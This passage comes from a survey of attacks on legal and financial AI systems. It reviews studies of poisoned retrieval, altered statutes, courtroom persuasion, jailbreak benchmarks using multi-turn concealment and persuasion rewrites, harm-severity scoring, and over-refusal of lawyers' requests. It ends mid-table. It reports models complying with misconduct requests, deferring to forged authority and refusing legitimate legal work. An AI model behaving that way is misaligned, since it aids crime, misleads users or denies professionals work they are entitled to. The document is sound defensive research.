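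CorruptRAG's rewritten version held up best, with success rates of 50% and 47% in the same two expanded sets. The plainer version fell to 14% and 10%, although the benchmark's summary describes that version, rather than the rewritten one, as staying effective. Extra documents containing the correct answer seem to help less against a fluent text that explains why that answer is supposedly out of date.

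An operator could apply this finding without new software, for instance by adding reliable guides that restate each important rule. Ten good guides to Norland's six-year limit would make the builder's article much harder to retrieve. But if Norland's parliament later changed the limit, the guides would crowd out the notice of the change, so the operator would have to update or remove them on the day the new law took effect.

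## Experiments with false or misapplied legal authority

Voting among passages or filtering for odd wording cannot establish which legal source governs a question, so much depends on how the model handles a misleading source. Four studies from 2025 and 2026 give models false, inapplicable or one-sided legal material and record how their answers change. All four put the material directly into the model's context, so they test the generation condition (whether a text misleads the model that reads it) but not the retrieval condition (whether a search would have found it).

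### Wrong charges in Chinese criminal cases

Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *J&H*, gave models the facts of Chinese criminal cases and asked which of four crimes the defendant had committed. In one example, about a factory fire, the right charge is negligently causing a serious accident, and arson is a plausible wrong answer. The three wrong options came from a list of crimes that lawyers easily confuse, which ten law graduate students helped compile. The questions came from two public collections, 15,806 from CAIL2018 and 3,323 from LEVEN. The figures below are for LEVEN, and the researchers describe the CAIL2018 results as similar.

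Each attack targets one part of a syllogism, in which a general rule (the major premise) and the facts of a case (the minor premise) lead to a conclusion. To attack the rule, the researchers added the statutory articles for a wrong crime or named that crime in the question. To attack the facts, they replaced words with synonyms, added the elements of a wrong crime, or added a scene-setting remark, such as that the night was dark and perfect for murder. To attack the conclusion, they added that the defendant had committed the wrong crime before, or that someone, ranging from a schoolchild to a judge, believed he was guilty of it now.

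They measured the damage with the performance drop ratio:

$$\mathrm{PDR}=1-\frac{\text{accuracy under attack}}{\text{accuracy without attack}}$$

Farui, a Chinese legal model, answered 84.9% of questions correctly without an attack and 55.5% under the most damaging one. Its drop ratio is 1 − 55.5/84.9, or about 35%. This differs from an attack success rate because answers that the attack happened to correct offset those it spoiled, and because the ratio doesn't show whether the model chose the crime named in the inserted text.

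| Inserted or changed text | GPT-3.5 | Baichuan2 | ChatGLM3 | Llama 3 | Farui |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statutes for a wrong crime | 7% | 6% | 11% | 31% | 3% |
| Wrong crime named in the question | 23% | 16% | 27% | 26% | 11% |
| Legal synonyms for key facts | 7% | 7% | 7% | 10% | 5% |
| Statutory elements of a wrong crime | 11% | 31% | 12% | 37% | 12% |
| A dark night | 0% | 2% | 2% | 5% | 3% |
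| An earlier crime by the defendant | 2% | 8% | 7% | 36% | 5% |
| A schoolchild's opinion | 18% | 8% | 13% | 38% | 12% |
| A law student's opinion | 23% | 17% | 22% | 40% | 20% |
| A lawyer's or judge's opinion | 21–29% | 19–21% | 29–32% | 43–44% | 22–35% |

The last row gives a range because the paper's description of the attacks appears to swap the wordings for lawyers and judges, so it is unclear which figure belongs to which.

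A schoolchild's opinion lowered accuracy more than inapplicable statutes did in all five models. Farui was the most accurate model, and inapplicable statutes barely affected it, but one sentence reporting a lawyer's or judge's opinion reduced its accuracy by between a fifth and a third. Opinions lowered accuracy most at the start or end of the prompt and least in the middle.

One row is harder to interpret because the researchers added the elements of the wrong crime to the end of the case facts, where a model could reasonably take them as further facts about the defendant. If it did, a different charge might have been the right answer.

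Hu and colleagues tried three remedies against the attacks that insert elements of a wrong crime. They first added the most relevant genuine provision to the prompt, as a good search would. For the statutory version of the attack, this cut Llama 3's drop from 37% to 13% and Baichuan2's from 31% to 16%, but barely changed Farui's. Asking the models to reason step by step through the elements of the crime made little difference, and it made Farui slightly worse. Showing the models two worked cases had mixed results, although Hu and colleagues conclude that it did not help. Baichuan2's drop shrank from 31% to 3%, while Farui's grew from 12% to 27%.

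The models are GPT-3.5 and others of its period, so these numbers are out of date. The three-part scheme has stayed more relevant, and a later study discussed below builds on it.

### Altered versions of European law

The wrong statutes in those tests were real, and a careful reader could have seen that they didn't fit the facts. In *Sycophants in the Courtroom*, Molfetta, Cocchieri and colleagues (2026) set a harder problem by altering the text of the law. They built LEGAL-LINK-EU, 1,127 multiple-choice questions about pairs of European Union acts dating from 1953 to 2025, taken from EUR-Lex, the official database of EU law.

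Each question is about how one act affects another, as recorded in EUR-Lex. The set has 161 questions for each of seven relations that a similarity search leaves out: an act may repeal another, repeal it implicitly, make it obsolete, extend its period of validity, extend its scope, complete it or correct it.

One question asks the model which fishing rules applied to saithe and herring on 30 December 1983. A new regulation had replaced an earlier one on saithe catches, but it covered only saithe, and an older regulation still governed herring. In the altered version, the title includes the word "uniform", a new clause applies the regulation to all fishing voyages, and another clause says it replaces all temporary arrangements. The provisions on herring are moved to a less obvious place. A reader would wrongly conclude that one regulation now covers both fish, although the text never says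 so outright.

The alterations were of four kinds, which the researchers could combine:

- Dates: when a rule takes effect or expires. In one case, an exemption that depended on when a regulation entered into force now depends on its publication.
- Scope: whom or what a rule covers, and its exceptions.
- Relation: which provision prevails over another or depends on it.
- Framing: side information that suggests a wrong reading.

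Each model answered the questions from memory, then with the genuine acts, then with altered ones. Its instructions were to watch for details that might be incomplete or misleading. Molfetta and colleagues ran the same three tests on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Model | Law, from memory | Law, genuine text | Law, altered text | Medicine, from memory | Medicine, helpful text | Medicine, altered text |
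|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 43.7 | 79.8 | 17.7 | 64.1 | 67.1 | 11.0 |
| Qwen3 8B | 50.1 | 86.1 | 20.3 | 67.3 | 68.1 | 18.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 46.7 | 68.0 | 31.8 | 62.6 | 63.7 | 11.9 |
| Ministral 3 14B | 53.4 | 87.3 | 19.5 | 67.6 | 68.8 | 13.0 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 53.9 | 88.4 | 13.7 | 80.7 | 82.9 | 51.5 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 62.6 | 92.5 | 13.4 | 84.1 | 86.4 | 54.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 70.5 | 97.5 | 14.0 | 86.9 | 89.7 | 18.8 |

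Each question has four options, so guessing would score about 25%. Six of the seven models scored lower than that on altered law because they followed the altered text to the wrong option.

Altering only a fifth of the text of the genuine acts cut GPT-OSS 20B's score from 88.4% to 35.7%. Scores fell further for some legal relations than for others. Gemini 2.5 Flash dropped from 98.8% to 7.1% on questions about repeal, but only from 96.5% to 44.2% on questions about extending what an act applies to.

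Molfetta and colleagues attribute the problem to sycophancy, a tendency to agree with whatever the model has been given, but that seems only partly right. If the 1983 regulation had really contained those clauses, the "wrong" answer would probably have been correct. The model had no genuine copy to compare with the forged text, and few people know the details of a herring quota from memory. A trainee solicitor given the same text might make the same mistake. Checking where the text came from could reveal the forgery, but reasoning better about its contents would not.

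### Did larger models defer more?

Molfetta and colleagues report that larger models were worse at resisting misleading authority. For instance, GPT-OSS 120B scored 13.4% on altered law, while the much smaller Qwen3 8B scored 20.3%. But these models come from different companies and differ in more than size. Size made little difference within each family. The larger Qwen model did slightly better than the smaller one, and the two GPT-OSS models scored almost the same.

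The paper's main measure of this tendency, the Citation Sycophancy Index, exaggerates the effect of size. The index is

$$\mathrm{CSI}=1-\frac{G-A}{1-A}=\frac{1-G}{1-A}$$

where G is accuracy with the genuine text and A is accuracy with the altered text. A lower score is supposed to mean more deference to false authority. The second form, which follows by simple algebra, is the error rate on genuine text divided by the error rate on altered text. A model can therefore get a "worse" score just by making fewer mistakes with genuine documents. GPT-OSS 20B scores 11.6/86.3, or 13.4%, and GPT-OSS 120B scores 7.5/86.6, or 8.7%. The larger model looks more deferential, but the two are almost equally easy to mislead. It simply reads real law better.

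Llama 3.1 8B held up best against altered law, at 31.8%, but was the worst at using genuine law, at 68.0%. Some of its apparent resistance may come from making less use of documents in general, which would also make it less useful for legal research.

Whether law is more vulnerable than medicine also depends on the comparison. Six of the seven models lost more accuracy in law when altered text replaced genuine text, but five of the seven lost more in medicine when answers based on altered text were compared with answers from memory. The first result partly reflects how much the genuine acts had helped, since the models knew far less about EU law than about medicine. The documents also differed, as the legal ones were official acts that settle the answer, while the medical ones were background passages written by a language model.

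### When models write the test

A language model, Gemini 3 Flash Preview, wrote both the questions and the altered documents. A second model, GPT-5 mini, scored draft questions while the researchers refined the instructions for writing them. Three more models audited 100 of the finished questions and judged that 80 required reasoning about dates, relations or more complex legal effects. The paper describes no review of the questions by lawyers.

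The audit used the genuine documents, so it could not show whether a reader could still reach the official answer from each altered text. Molfetta and colleagues compared the wording of the original and altered versions, but similar wording can have a different legal effect. Some alterations may have made the official answer plainly wrong according to the altered text, and the scores would then overstate how poorly the models reasoned. A lawyer could sort a sample of the alterations into those that a careful reader should catch and those that nobody could catch without another source.

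Multiple-choice questions carry a further risk, because the wording of the options can evidently give answers away. On a separate set of general legal questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash picked the right answer 65% of the time when given the options without the question, and 52% of the time on the medical equivalent. When the researchers replaced the correct option with "none of the provided options is correct", its legal score fell from 87% to 52%.

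A clear advantage of using models to write a test is scale. Lawyers would need a very long time to write more than a thousand questions about pairs of EU acts, each with a plausible forgery. The large drop for every model is probably real, since it far exceeds any likely share of faulty questions. The smaller differences between models are much less certain.

### Changes that should alter the answer

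Both studies described so far count a changed answer as a failure. Chen, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Which Changes Matter?*, argue that a test of legal reasoning also needs changes that ought to alter the answer. Suppose that Norland gives a customer six years to sue on an ordinary contract and twelve years on a contract made by deed. A tester makes two new versions of one set of facts. The first adds a note in which an unnamed expert says the limit is three years. The second reveals that the customer's contract was a deed.

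| Model | Expert's note added (answer should stay at six) | Contract was a deed (answer should become twelve) |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores anything new | Six, correct | Six, wrong |
| Follows anything new | Three, wrong | Twelve, correct |
| Applies the law | Six, correct | Twelve, correct |

Both versions are needed to identify a model that applies the law, because a model that ignores everything would get full marks on the first alone, and one that accepts everything would do well on the second alone. Using both would also show whether Llama 3.1 8B's resistance comes from judging the material or from ignoring it.

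Chen and colleagues sort the changes by whether they should affect the answer. Changes that should make no difference include the defendant's wealth or ethnicity, rewording, inapplicable statutes and irrelevant expert opinions. Relevant changes include intent, the amount stolen, the severity of the harm, and exceptions such as self-defence. When the answer changes, they also check whether the new one is correct, because one wrong answer could replace another.

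They built LexGuard, a system designed to pass both kinds of test. Language models first translate Chinese criminal statutes into formal conditions. For each case, one model acting as prosecutor and another as defence lawyer extract the facts and propose statutes. A solver, a program that checks whether a set of logical conditions can all hold at once, then determines which statutes apply.

In the paper's example, a man sold two grams of methamphetamine. The solver checks the sentencing rules for drug dealing from the most severe down. The rules for large quantities, for 10 to 50 grams, and for small quantities with serious circumstances do not apply. That leaves the rule for small quantities without serious circumstances, which carries a maximum sentence of three years. A stray remark that a judge thought the man deserved life in prison satisfies none of the rules' conditions, so it should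 have no effect.

The solver can check only the facts it receives, though. In the same example, the case description, as printed in the paper, mentions earlier administrative detentions and periods of compulsory drug treatment. The extraction step records these as earlier convictions, so the solver confirms that the man is a repeat offender who should receive a heavier punishment. An attacker could target the extraction step by planting a false fact instead of a false rule.

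The researchers compared LexGuard with GPT-5.2, the model it runs on. To test changes that should alter the answer, they used 8,000 short paired cases. After the change, LexGuard named exactly the right statutes 77% of the time, compared with 69% for GPT-5.2 alone. It also did better at telling apart similar crimes, such as theft and fraud. When one or more statutes from such a group applied, LexGuard chose exactly the right ones 89% of the time, compared with 59% for GPT-5.2.

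The results are much weaker for changes that should not affect the answer. The researchers added fabricated authority, demands for a particular verdict, attempts to give the model a new role, or text that imitated the expected output. When the system had originally answered a case correctly, these attacks caused an error 49.9% of the time with LexGuard and 56.3% with GPT-5.2 alone. Adding step-by-step instructions or worked examples to GPT-5.2, in the style of Hu and colleagues, lowered the rate only to about 54%.

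Even these figures rest on little evidence. An answer counted as correct only if it listed every applicable statute and no others, and the study's real cases average four or five statutes each, so few cases passed before the attack. In one breakdown, fabricated authority has a 50% success rate against LexGuard, but the underlying numbers imply that this was two cases out of four. The breakdown also fits poorly with the overall results. It puts LexGuard's accuracy before the attack at 5% to 11%, while the overall results imply about 31%.

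Chen and colleagues acknowledge that LexGuard handles statutes but not case law and can't represent deliberately vague rules. It also takes nearly two minutes per case. The pairing of changes is probably the more useful contribution, because other researchers can apply it to any system.

### Persuasion in a simulated court

Some changes fit neither side of that division. A good legal argument can properly change a judge's mind without adding a new fact or changing a statute. Suttle and Lillis (2026) studied this kind of persuasion in simulated courts in *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, which extends an earlier paper, *Persuadability and LLMs as Legal Decision Tools*.

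The researchers took 15 appeals in which the real judges had disagreed, so the cases had no agreed right answer. Five came from the United States, five from England and Wales, and five from Ireland. Four models acted as advocates and wrote 1,200 arguments in total. In each trial, a model acting as judge received the facts, the legal issue and one argument for each side, written by different advocates. The researchers assigned advocates to sides at random, so a judge that ignored the quality of the arguments would favour each advocate about half the time.

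For two advocates who win m₁ and m₂ of n trials against each other, they define persuadability as

$$p_2=\frac{|m_1-m_2|}{2n}$$

If one advocate wins 75 of 100 trials, the measure is (75 − 25)/200, or 0.25, the amount by which that advocate's win rate exceeds one half. The paper reports that the stronger advocate won between 58% and 71% of trials on average across 20 judge configurations, although the largest value in its table implies 70%. In the most unequal pairings, the stronger advocate won between 63% and just over 90% of trials.

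A low score on this measure does not always mean good judgement. GPT-5 nano with minimal reasoning was the least persuadable judge, but it changed its decision in 58% of trials when the researchers swapped the order of the two sides, which suggests that it could hardly tell the arguments apart. Gemini 3.1 Pro changed its decision in 11%. Both would look fairly steady in a test that only counted how often the better advocate won.

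Suttle and Lillis also gave each judge an argument for one side only, always against the answer the model had reached by itself. This test is closer to a RAG system that retrieves one party's brief but not the reply. Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.1 changed their answers in 7% to 19% of trials, though some of those changes are ordinary variation between runs. DeepSeek's models changed their answers in about three-quarters of trials, and Qwen3 32B did so in 81% to 93%.

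The prompt's format also mattered. When the prompt included the model's own earlier answer, as in a conversation, Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed its answer in 55% to 66% of trials, compared with 11% to 18% without it. GPT-5.1 became less likely to change its answer. A lawyer who disputes an assistant's answer in a chat may therefore get a different result from one who puts the same argument in a new question.

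These large models resisted a one-sided argument far better than the models in the EU study resisted an altered statute. The comparison is only suggestive because the models and questions differ, but the gap makes sense. A model can compare an argument with others that it learned in training or can generate, but it can't derive the text of a regulation by reasoning.

### Where persuasion becomes manipulation

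Suttle and Lillis say a judge must be open to argument without simply siding with the better advocate. A judge whom nobody can persuade gives no real hearing. Scottish Legal News, in *Study: AI judges risk being too persuadable*, reports the researchers' concern that a judge who is too easily persuaded could give an advantage to whoever has better lawyers or better AI tools. This advantage would be unfair even if every argument were honest.

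An argument's success therefore doesn't show whether it was manipulative. Suppose the Norland builder's lawyer argues that the six years began when the builder finished the work, not when the customer found the defect, and cites two real cases. If the model agrees, it has responded to a legal argument, and the customer's lawyer can answer with other cases. If the brief instead cites a judgment that doesn't exist, or presents a repealed statute as current, the model's agreement rests on false information about the sources. A better counter-argument may not help until somebody checks the citation.

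The builder could also publish the honest version of the argument as an anonymous guide, laid out to look like advice from a court. Every statement in it might be defensible, but a reader would give it the weight of a neutral source. Hidden text in a court filing is worse, because the other side can't see it or reply to it. Suttle and Lillis cite an account of the right to a fair hearing under which a decision must rest only on material the parties could see and answer. A planted document fails that standard even if it is accurate.

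On this view, manipulation involves making a false statement about the sources, or hiding who is speaking or what they have said. The line is not always clear. An advocate who leaves out an unhelpful case has said nothing false, but the omission can mislead the model if nobody else supplies the case. A RAG system can help by labelling each passage with its author and the author's role, so that the model receives "the builder's lawyer argues" along with the argument.

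Sensitivity to order is a separate fault, in which the model's answer changes without either deception or a good reason. An attacker could still exploit it if the system lists passages by rank, because raising a document's rank also gives some control over where it appears in the model's input.

### From the model's context back to the corpus

None of these four studies plants a document in a legal corpus, runs a retriever over it and then scores the resulting answer. Molfetta and colleagues excluded complete RAG systems to separate reasoning errors from retrieval errors. Xian and colleagues' test on Australian legal questions measured only whether the planted texts ranked highly in retrieval.

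Multiplying the two sets of results would give little indication of how often a full attack on a legal system would succeed, because the texts that ranked highly and the texts that misled models were different texts. The EU study also replaced genuine acts with altered ones, whereas an outsider who plants a false version of a statute usually leaves the true version in the corpus. The model might then receive both, and none of these results show which it would follow.

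The experiments correspond to particular routes into a legal system. The altered EU acts resemble an insider or compromised supplier editing a trusted database and leaving no correct copy. The inserted opinions in the Chinese cases are more like a remark in a document that one party uploads to the case file. The one-sided arguments are like a search that finds only one party's brief. In the first two situations, the retrieval condition may be easy to meet because the false text is in a document that the system would have fetched anyway. An outsider who has to add a new document to the corpus and get it ranked above the genuine statute faces a harder task than any tested in these four studies.

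## Jailbreak tests in legal and financial settings

In the experiments described so far, the attacker misleads a user who has asked an honest question. In a jailbreak test, the researcher plays a user who wants help with a crime or other misconduct, and the model fails if it gives that help. In most of these tests, the researcher sends requests straight to a model, with no corpus or search.

### What counts as a failure

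Three users of an assistant in Norland might ask for help they should not get. A bookkeeper wants to take money from her employer without leaving a trace, which is a crime. A lawyer wants to act for both a builder and the buyer who is suing him, without telling either of them. That breaches his professional duties whether or not it is a crime. A fund manager wants to repackage a product to avoid disclosing its risks, which evades financial regulation.

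*LJ-Bench* (Tseng, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models help with crimes, and *TRIDENT* (Hui, Dong and colleagues, 2025) tests whether they help professionals break their codes of conduct. *Learning to Conceal Risk* (Cheng, Jin and colleagues, 2025) covers financial misconduct, including ways around regulation. The tests overlap. For example, insider trading breaks investment professionals' code of conduct and is also one of the financial misconduct categories.

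The differences affect how easily a model can detect a bad request. The bookkeeper's question reveals her bad intent, but the lawyer's and the fund manager's could pass for ordinary work, and a model can detect the problem only by applying the relevant rule.

### Breaches of professional duty

Hui and colleagues took their definition of harm from three professional codes: the American Bar Association's rules for lawyers, the CFA Institute's standards for investment professionals, and the American Medical Association's principles for doctors. A request counts as harmful if granting it would break a specific rule, such as the duty to keep client information confidential or treat all clients fairly.

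The researchers used language models to write the requests. When asked directly for requests that would break a rule, the models failed to produce them over 40% of the time, so the researchers used jailbreaks. To choose a method, they showed ten annotators one request from each of eight combinations of jailbreak and model, all based on the same legal rule, and asked them to rank the requests by how realistic and harmful they were. The annotators ranked GPT-4o with PAIR first. In PAIR, an attacking model keeps revising its prompt after each refusal. This combination supplied 750 of the 1,000 candidates in each field. The ranking covered only law, and it doesn't show how large the differences between the combinations were.

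Three annotators then checked each request, and Hui and colleagues kept only those that all three judged to be clear breaches. This left 887 requests in law, 911 in finance and 837 in medicine. Hui and colleagues call the annotators domain experts, but required only a degree, relevant coursework and a score of at least 90% on a 20-question ethics quiz, not a professional licence.

In the test itself, Hui and colleagues sent the plain requests, without the jailbreaks, to 19 models, three times each. They tested specialised models only in their own field. Two other language models scored each answer from 1 (a clear refusal) to 5 (full compliance).

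GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash were among the safest models. Open general-purpose models, such as Qwen3 and Mixtral, often began by refusing and then listed tactics the user could still apply. Several models trained for law or finance did worst. DISC-LawLLM and Saul-7B in law, and FS-LLaMA in finance, frequently complied when a request resembled the work they were trained for. When a user wanted to show clients only the profitable years, FS-LLaMA described how some advisers select strong quarters. FinGPT, another financial model, refused because this would be misleading.

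This result doesn't prove that specialised training makes a model less safe, because most of the specialised models are small and the paper does not compare each one with the general model it was built from. AdaptLLM-Finance-7B also did relatively well, which Hui and colleagues think may be because its training data included clearer examples of compliance. Still, a law firm shouldn't assume that a legal model has learned legal ethics along with legal language.

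Two versions of Llama Guard also did well, and the newer one came close to GPT-4o. Meta designed Llama Guard to screen other models' inputs and outputs, so its results show that a filter can recognise many of these requests but don't show whether a useful assistant can.

Some of the requests are less clearly wrong than the unanimous votes suggest. In one, a lawyer asks for a memo telling colleagues to cross-examine witnesses more aggressively and unsettle them. The benchmark classifies this as improper conduct in court, and its model answer is a reminder to stay respectful. Many trial lawyers would see hard questioning as part of the job, and a useful assistant might write the memo and explain the limits.

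### Help with crime

Tseng and colleagues list 76 types of crime, based mainly on California law and the Model Penal Code, a model statute that many American states have drawn on. Earlier safety tests covered 41 of these barely or not at all. They wrote 630 questions by hand, 4 to 20 per crime, about how to prepare it, where and when to commit it, and how to increase its effects.

Researchers tested 16 models, including several versions of GPT and Gemini, and used Gemini 1.5 Pro to score the answers from 1 to 5. Answers to plain questions scored lowest. The most effective attacks used a second model to rewrite the request repeatedly based on the target's answers. Under these attacks, every GPT and Gemini model averaged at least 4.5 in each group of crimes, except for one average of 4.2.

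A simpler method did nearly as well against the Gemini models. It rewrites the request once, using persuasion such as an appeal to authority or evidence, and does not adapt to the model's answer. This matters for professional assistants because real lawyers and compliance officers often mention their authority and reasons too.

Crimes missing from earlier tests produced higher scores than crimes those tests included. Embezzlement, the Norland bookkeeper's crime, was among the highest-scoring types under five different attacks. The higher scores may be because developers have trained their models against the crimes in existing tests, though the new questions may also differ in other ways. A legal or financial firm therefore can't rely on a good result in a general safety test that leaves out the crimes its staff deal with.

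Tseng and colleagues' detailed results do not fit well with their abstract, which states that models are more vulnerable on crimes that harm society than on those that harm individuals. Under nearly every attack, the Gemini models scored highest on crimes against property, a group that includes money laundering. Most of the open models scored lower on crimes against society than on crimes against people or property.

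The models are also dated (they include GPT-3.5 and Gemini 1), and the researchers ran the rewriting attacks on only two of the open models. A more lasting limitation is that the researchers assume everyone who asks one of these questions intends harm. They acknowledge that students and lawyers might ask the same questions, but chose to put safety first.

### Financial misconduct over several messages

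Cheng and colleagues built FinRisk-Bench, a set of 522 requests in six categories: tax evasion, money laundering, insider trading, market manipulation, regulatory circumvention and financial fraud. They took 240 requests from existing safety tests. They used GPT-4o to write another 240 and to turn ordinary questions from banks' help pages into 42 malicious ones. Three experts in financial regulation reviewed the 282 requests that GPT-4o wrote, but not the 240 from existing tests.

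The attack takes place over a conversation in which an attacking model presents the request as professional business and, if the target refuses, writes a follow-up that sounds more legitimate. A small additional model predicts how well the next message should hide its purpose and learns from successful attacks. GPT-4.1 counts an attempt as successful if the answer is specific, usable and likely to lead to a breach of financial rules.

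With up to five rounds, the attack succeeded 95% of the time on average across nine models. The rate was over 98% for GPT-4o and for OpenAI's reasoning model o1, and 79% for Claude Sonnet 4, the most resistant model. Instructing GPT-4o to put safety first lowered its rate only from 99% to 85%.

Against GPT-4o, a single message succeeded 43% of the time. One follow-up raised this to 74%, two raised it to 90%, and five raised it to 98%, all without the additional model. Some of this gain may come from having more tries. If six messages each had an independent 43% chance, at least one would succeed in 97% of attempts. Real messages are not independent, because a model that refuses one version will often refuse the next. More tries are also not enough on their own. Crescendo, an older conversational attack with the same number of rounds, succeeded only 28% of the time against GPT-4o.

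No single attack gives a reliable ranking of the models. A single-message attack that hides a request inside a coding task succeeded 78% of the time against Claude Sonnet 4 but 7% of the time against o1. A tester who used only that attack would have concluded that o1 was much safer, even though the conversational attack succeeded more often against o1 than against Claude Sonnet 4.

As a conversation continues, it also becomes harder to say what the model has done wrong. Cheng and colleagues rated the risk of the messages sent to GPT-4o, using the same criteria as for its answers. In the first round, 21% of the messages were high-risk. After two rounds of rewriting, none were high-risk, and by the fifth round, 40% were low-risk. A compliance officer might send a very similar message for a good reason. The benchmark has no matching set of honest questions, so it doesn't test whether a model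 that resisted the attack would still answer the compliance officer.

*FinRegGuard* tests whether five small open models can recognise attempts to evade regulation. It provides 100,000 examples based on 75 American regulatory documents.

### Scoring the severity of an answer

An attack success rate counts a vague hint about tax evasion the same as a complete plan. Dimino, Sarmah and Pasquali (2026), in *Risk-Adjusted Harm Scoring for Automated Red Teaming for LLMs in Financial Services*, propose a score that also reflects how serious each failure is. They wrote 989 requests with the help of financial experts and language models, covering areas including market abuse, fraud, unfair lending and cryptocurrency.

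Three language models judge each answer as a refusal, a safe alternative (a refusal with lawful, general guidance) or a harmful disclosure. Each judge also rates the severity and notes whether the answer includes a legal or ethical disclaimer. The score for answer i, before a penalty for disagreement, is

$$r_i=\alpha\,p_i^{SA}-(1-\alpha)\,p_i^{HD}\,\bar{w}_i\,(1-\gamma\,\bar{d}_i)$$

Here p^SA and p^HD are the shares of judges who chose "safe alternative" and "harmful disclosure". The severity w̄ is an average over the judges who found harm, with low severity worth 1/3, medium 2/3 and high 1. The share of judges who saw a disclaimer is d̄. The Risk-Adjusted Harm Score (RAHS) is then an average over all N answers:

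$$\mathrm{RAHS}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big(r_i-\lambda\,\tilde{H}_i\big)$$

H̃ measures disagreement among the judges, from 0 when they all choose the same label to 1 when each chooses a different one. Dimino and colleagues set α to 0.5, γ to 0.2 and λ to 0.1. A higher score is better, and a plain refusal on which the judges agree scores 0.

Suppose three Norland banks each test an assistant with four requests, the judges always agree, and no answer has a disclaimer. A low-severity disclosure then scores −0.5 × 1/3, or about −0.167, and a high-severity one scores −0.5.

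| Assistant | Refusals | Low-severity disclosures | High-severity disclosures | Attack success rate | RAHS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 2 | 0 | 50% | −0.083 |
| B | 2 | 0 | 2 | 50% | −0.250 |
| C | 1 | 3 | 0 | 75% | −0.125 |

A and B have the same attack success rate, but A scores better because its disclosures are less serious. C also scores better than B, even though it fails more often. If both of B's harmful answers had carried a disclaimer, its score would have improved only to −0.2, so adding a warning does not fully offset a harmful answer.

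The published results also include pairs of models with the same success rate but different scores. After up to five rounds of attack, Qwen2.5-32B and Olmo-3-32B both had a success rate of 98.6%, but they scored −0.338 and −0.363. Nemotron-Nano-9B and Qwen3-8B were both at 98.9%, with scores of −0.304 and −0.341. Different handling of the few unsuccessful requests could explain only about 0.01 of each gap, so most of it must come from differences in severity, disclaimers and agreement among the judges.

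The weights are a matter of judgement. Under this formula, three low-severity disclosures count as much as one of high severity, but a bank might consider one workable money-laundering plan far worse than a hundred vague hints. The score also rates each answer separately, so it would miss a user who assembles a plan from several harmless-looking answers. A firm that uses the score should choose its own weights and report the plain success rate beside it.

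Dimino and colleagues tested nine open models with at most 72 billion parameters. In the single-message test, success rates ranged from 53% to 92% at the least random setting. Those rates are probably higher than a bank would see, because the researchers' system prompt told the model to act as an expert who explains financial crime frankly and without moral judgement, a role no sensible bank would give its assistant.

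By the fifth round, success rates had risen to between 80% and 99.5%. They could not have fallen, because the researchers continued only the attacks that had not yet succeeded. Dimino and colleagues' scores don't clearly support their conclusion that the disclosures also became more severe over the rounds. For Nemotron-3-Nano, harmful answers rose by 26% between the second and fifth rounds, while the score worsened by only 19%. If anything, this suggests that the later disclosures were milder on average.

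### When the lawyer has a good reason to ask

Defence lawyers in embezzlement cases need to understand how someone could have taken the money and hidden it, and so do prosecutors, judges and auditors. A model that refused to explain this to any of them would still get a perfect score on LJ-Bench.

Kucherenko, Brouchoud and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Object More*, studied this problem, known as over-refusal. They tested four small models that a court or law firm could run on its own computers to keep case files private. The 1,000 requests came from OR-Bench, a public set of harmless requests that sound harmful, and were divided equally among violence, sexual content, and harmful, illegal and unethical conduct. They sent each request on its own, then with an opening sentence in which the user claimed to be a defence lawyer or to work for a national supreme court.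 They adapted the court version from prompts in use at a real supreme court.

Adding an opening sentence that explained who was asking made three of the four models refuse 2 to 20 times as often. The largest relative increases started from very few refusals. In English, for example, Llama 3.1 refused 1 of 200 requests about sexual content without the opening sentence and 15 with the court version. The fourth model, Qwen3, almost never refused.

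The effect could be much larger in absolute terms in other languages. The table combines the published counts for all five topics.

| Model | French, request alone | French, with court opening | German, request alone | German, with court opening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 16.5% | 46.1% | 16.0% | 52.1% |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 6.2% | 12.5% | 4.0% | 7.4% |
| Apertus 8B | 1.4% | 25.0% | 1.9% | 3.1% |
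| Qwen3 8B | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 0.1% |

Kucherenko and colleagues describe the effect as much weaker in German than in French. That is true of Apertus, but Llama's refusals rose slightly more in German. A Swiss court that works in both languages would have to test its chosen model in each.

They also tried 30 real legal documents. In English, Llama 3.1 refused 3 of them without the opening sentence and 16 with it. Hui and colleagues had found that the same model wrongly refused only 0.8% of safe legal prompts, but they took those prompts from a set of questions about case holdings, which rarely sound like requests for help with misconduct. Their low rates are therefore weak evidence of how a model would treat a criminal lawyer's files.

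The study counted refusals by searching for typical phrases, which can miss indirect refusals. It also didn't test a neutral opening sentence, such as one from a teacher, so the increase might come from any personal introduction rather than from legal authority in particular. Because it used no truly harmful requests, it can't show whether the extra caution would have stopped anyone dangerous.

These results seem to conflict with those of Tseng and colleagues, who found that persuasion, including appeals to authority, made models more willing to help with crimes. But the studies used different models and requests. The persuasive attack also rewrites the whole request, while Kucherenko and colleagues added one fixed sentence. The same model could show both effects, refusing honest lawyers who briefly state their role while helping attackers who argue more persuasively. Testing this would require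 adding the same openings to matched pairs of harmful and legitimate requests.

Over-refusal can also be unfair to the people in a case. If an assistant will summarise a contract dispute but not a sexual assault file, work on the assault case may take longer. Kucherenko and colleagues raise this as a possible source of bias, even when staff use the model only to translate or summarise. It is hard to make a model block misuse without also refusing legitimate work, because it can't check whether a user really is a defence lawyer, and the same explanation of an embezzlement scheme might help a lawyer and a thief equally well. The firm can judge requests better, since it knows who has logged in and which case they are working on.

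### A comparison with newer models

Most of the models in these legal and financial tests are from 2025 or earlier. Nicola Franco (2026) provides a more current baseline in *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, which tests Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and Fable 5.1. Franco heads the AI Security Lab at the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence, which is independent of Anthropic, and used the lab's own testing software.

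The test covers 7,826 harmful requests in ten categories. Five models from different companies judged the apparent successes, and Franco counted only those that at least four of the five judged harmful. The table gives the success rates for the two attacks used on all three models. In the tree search, an attacking model tries several versions of a request and develops the most promising. The persuasion attack rewrites each request once, as in LJ-Bench.

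| Requests | Attack | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
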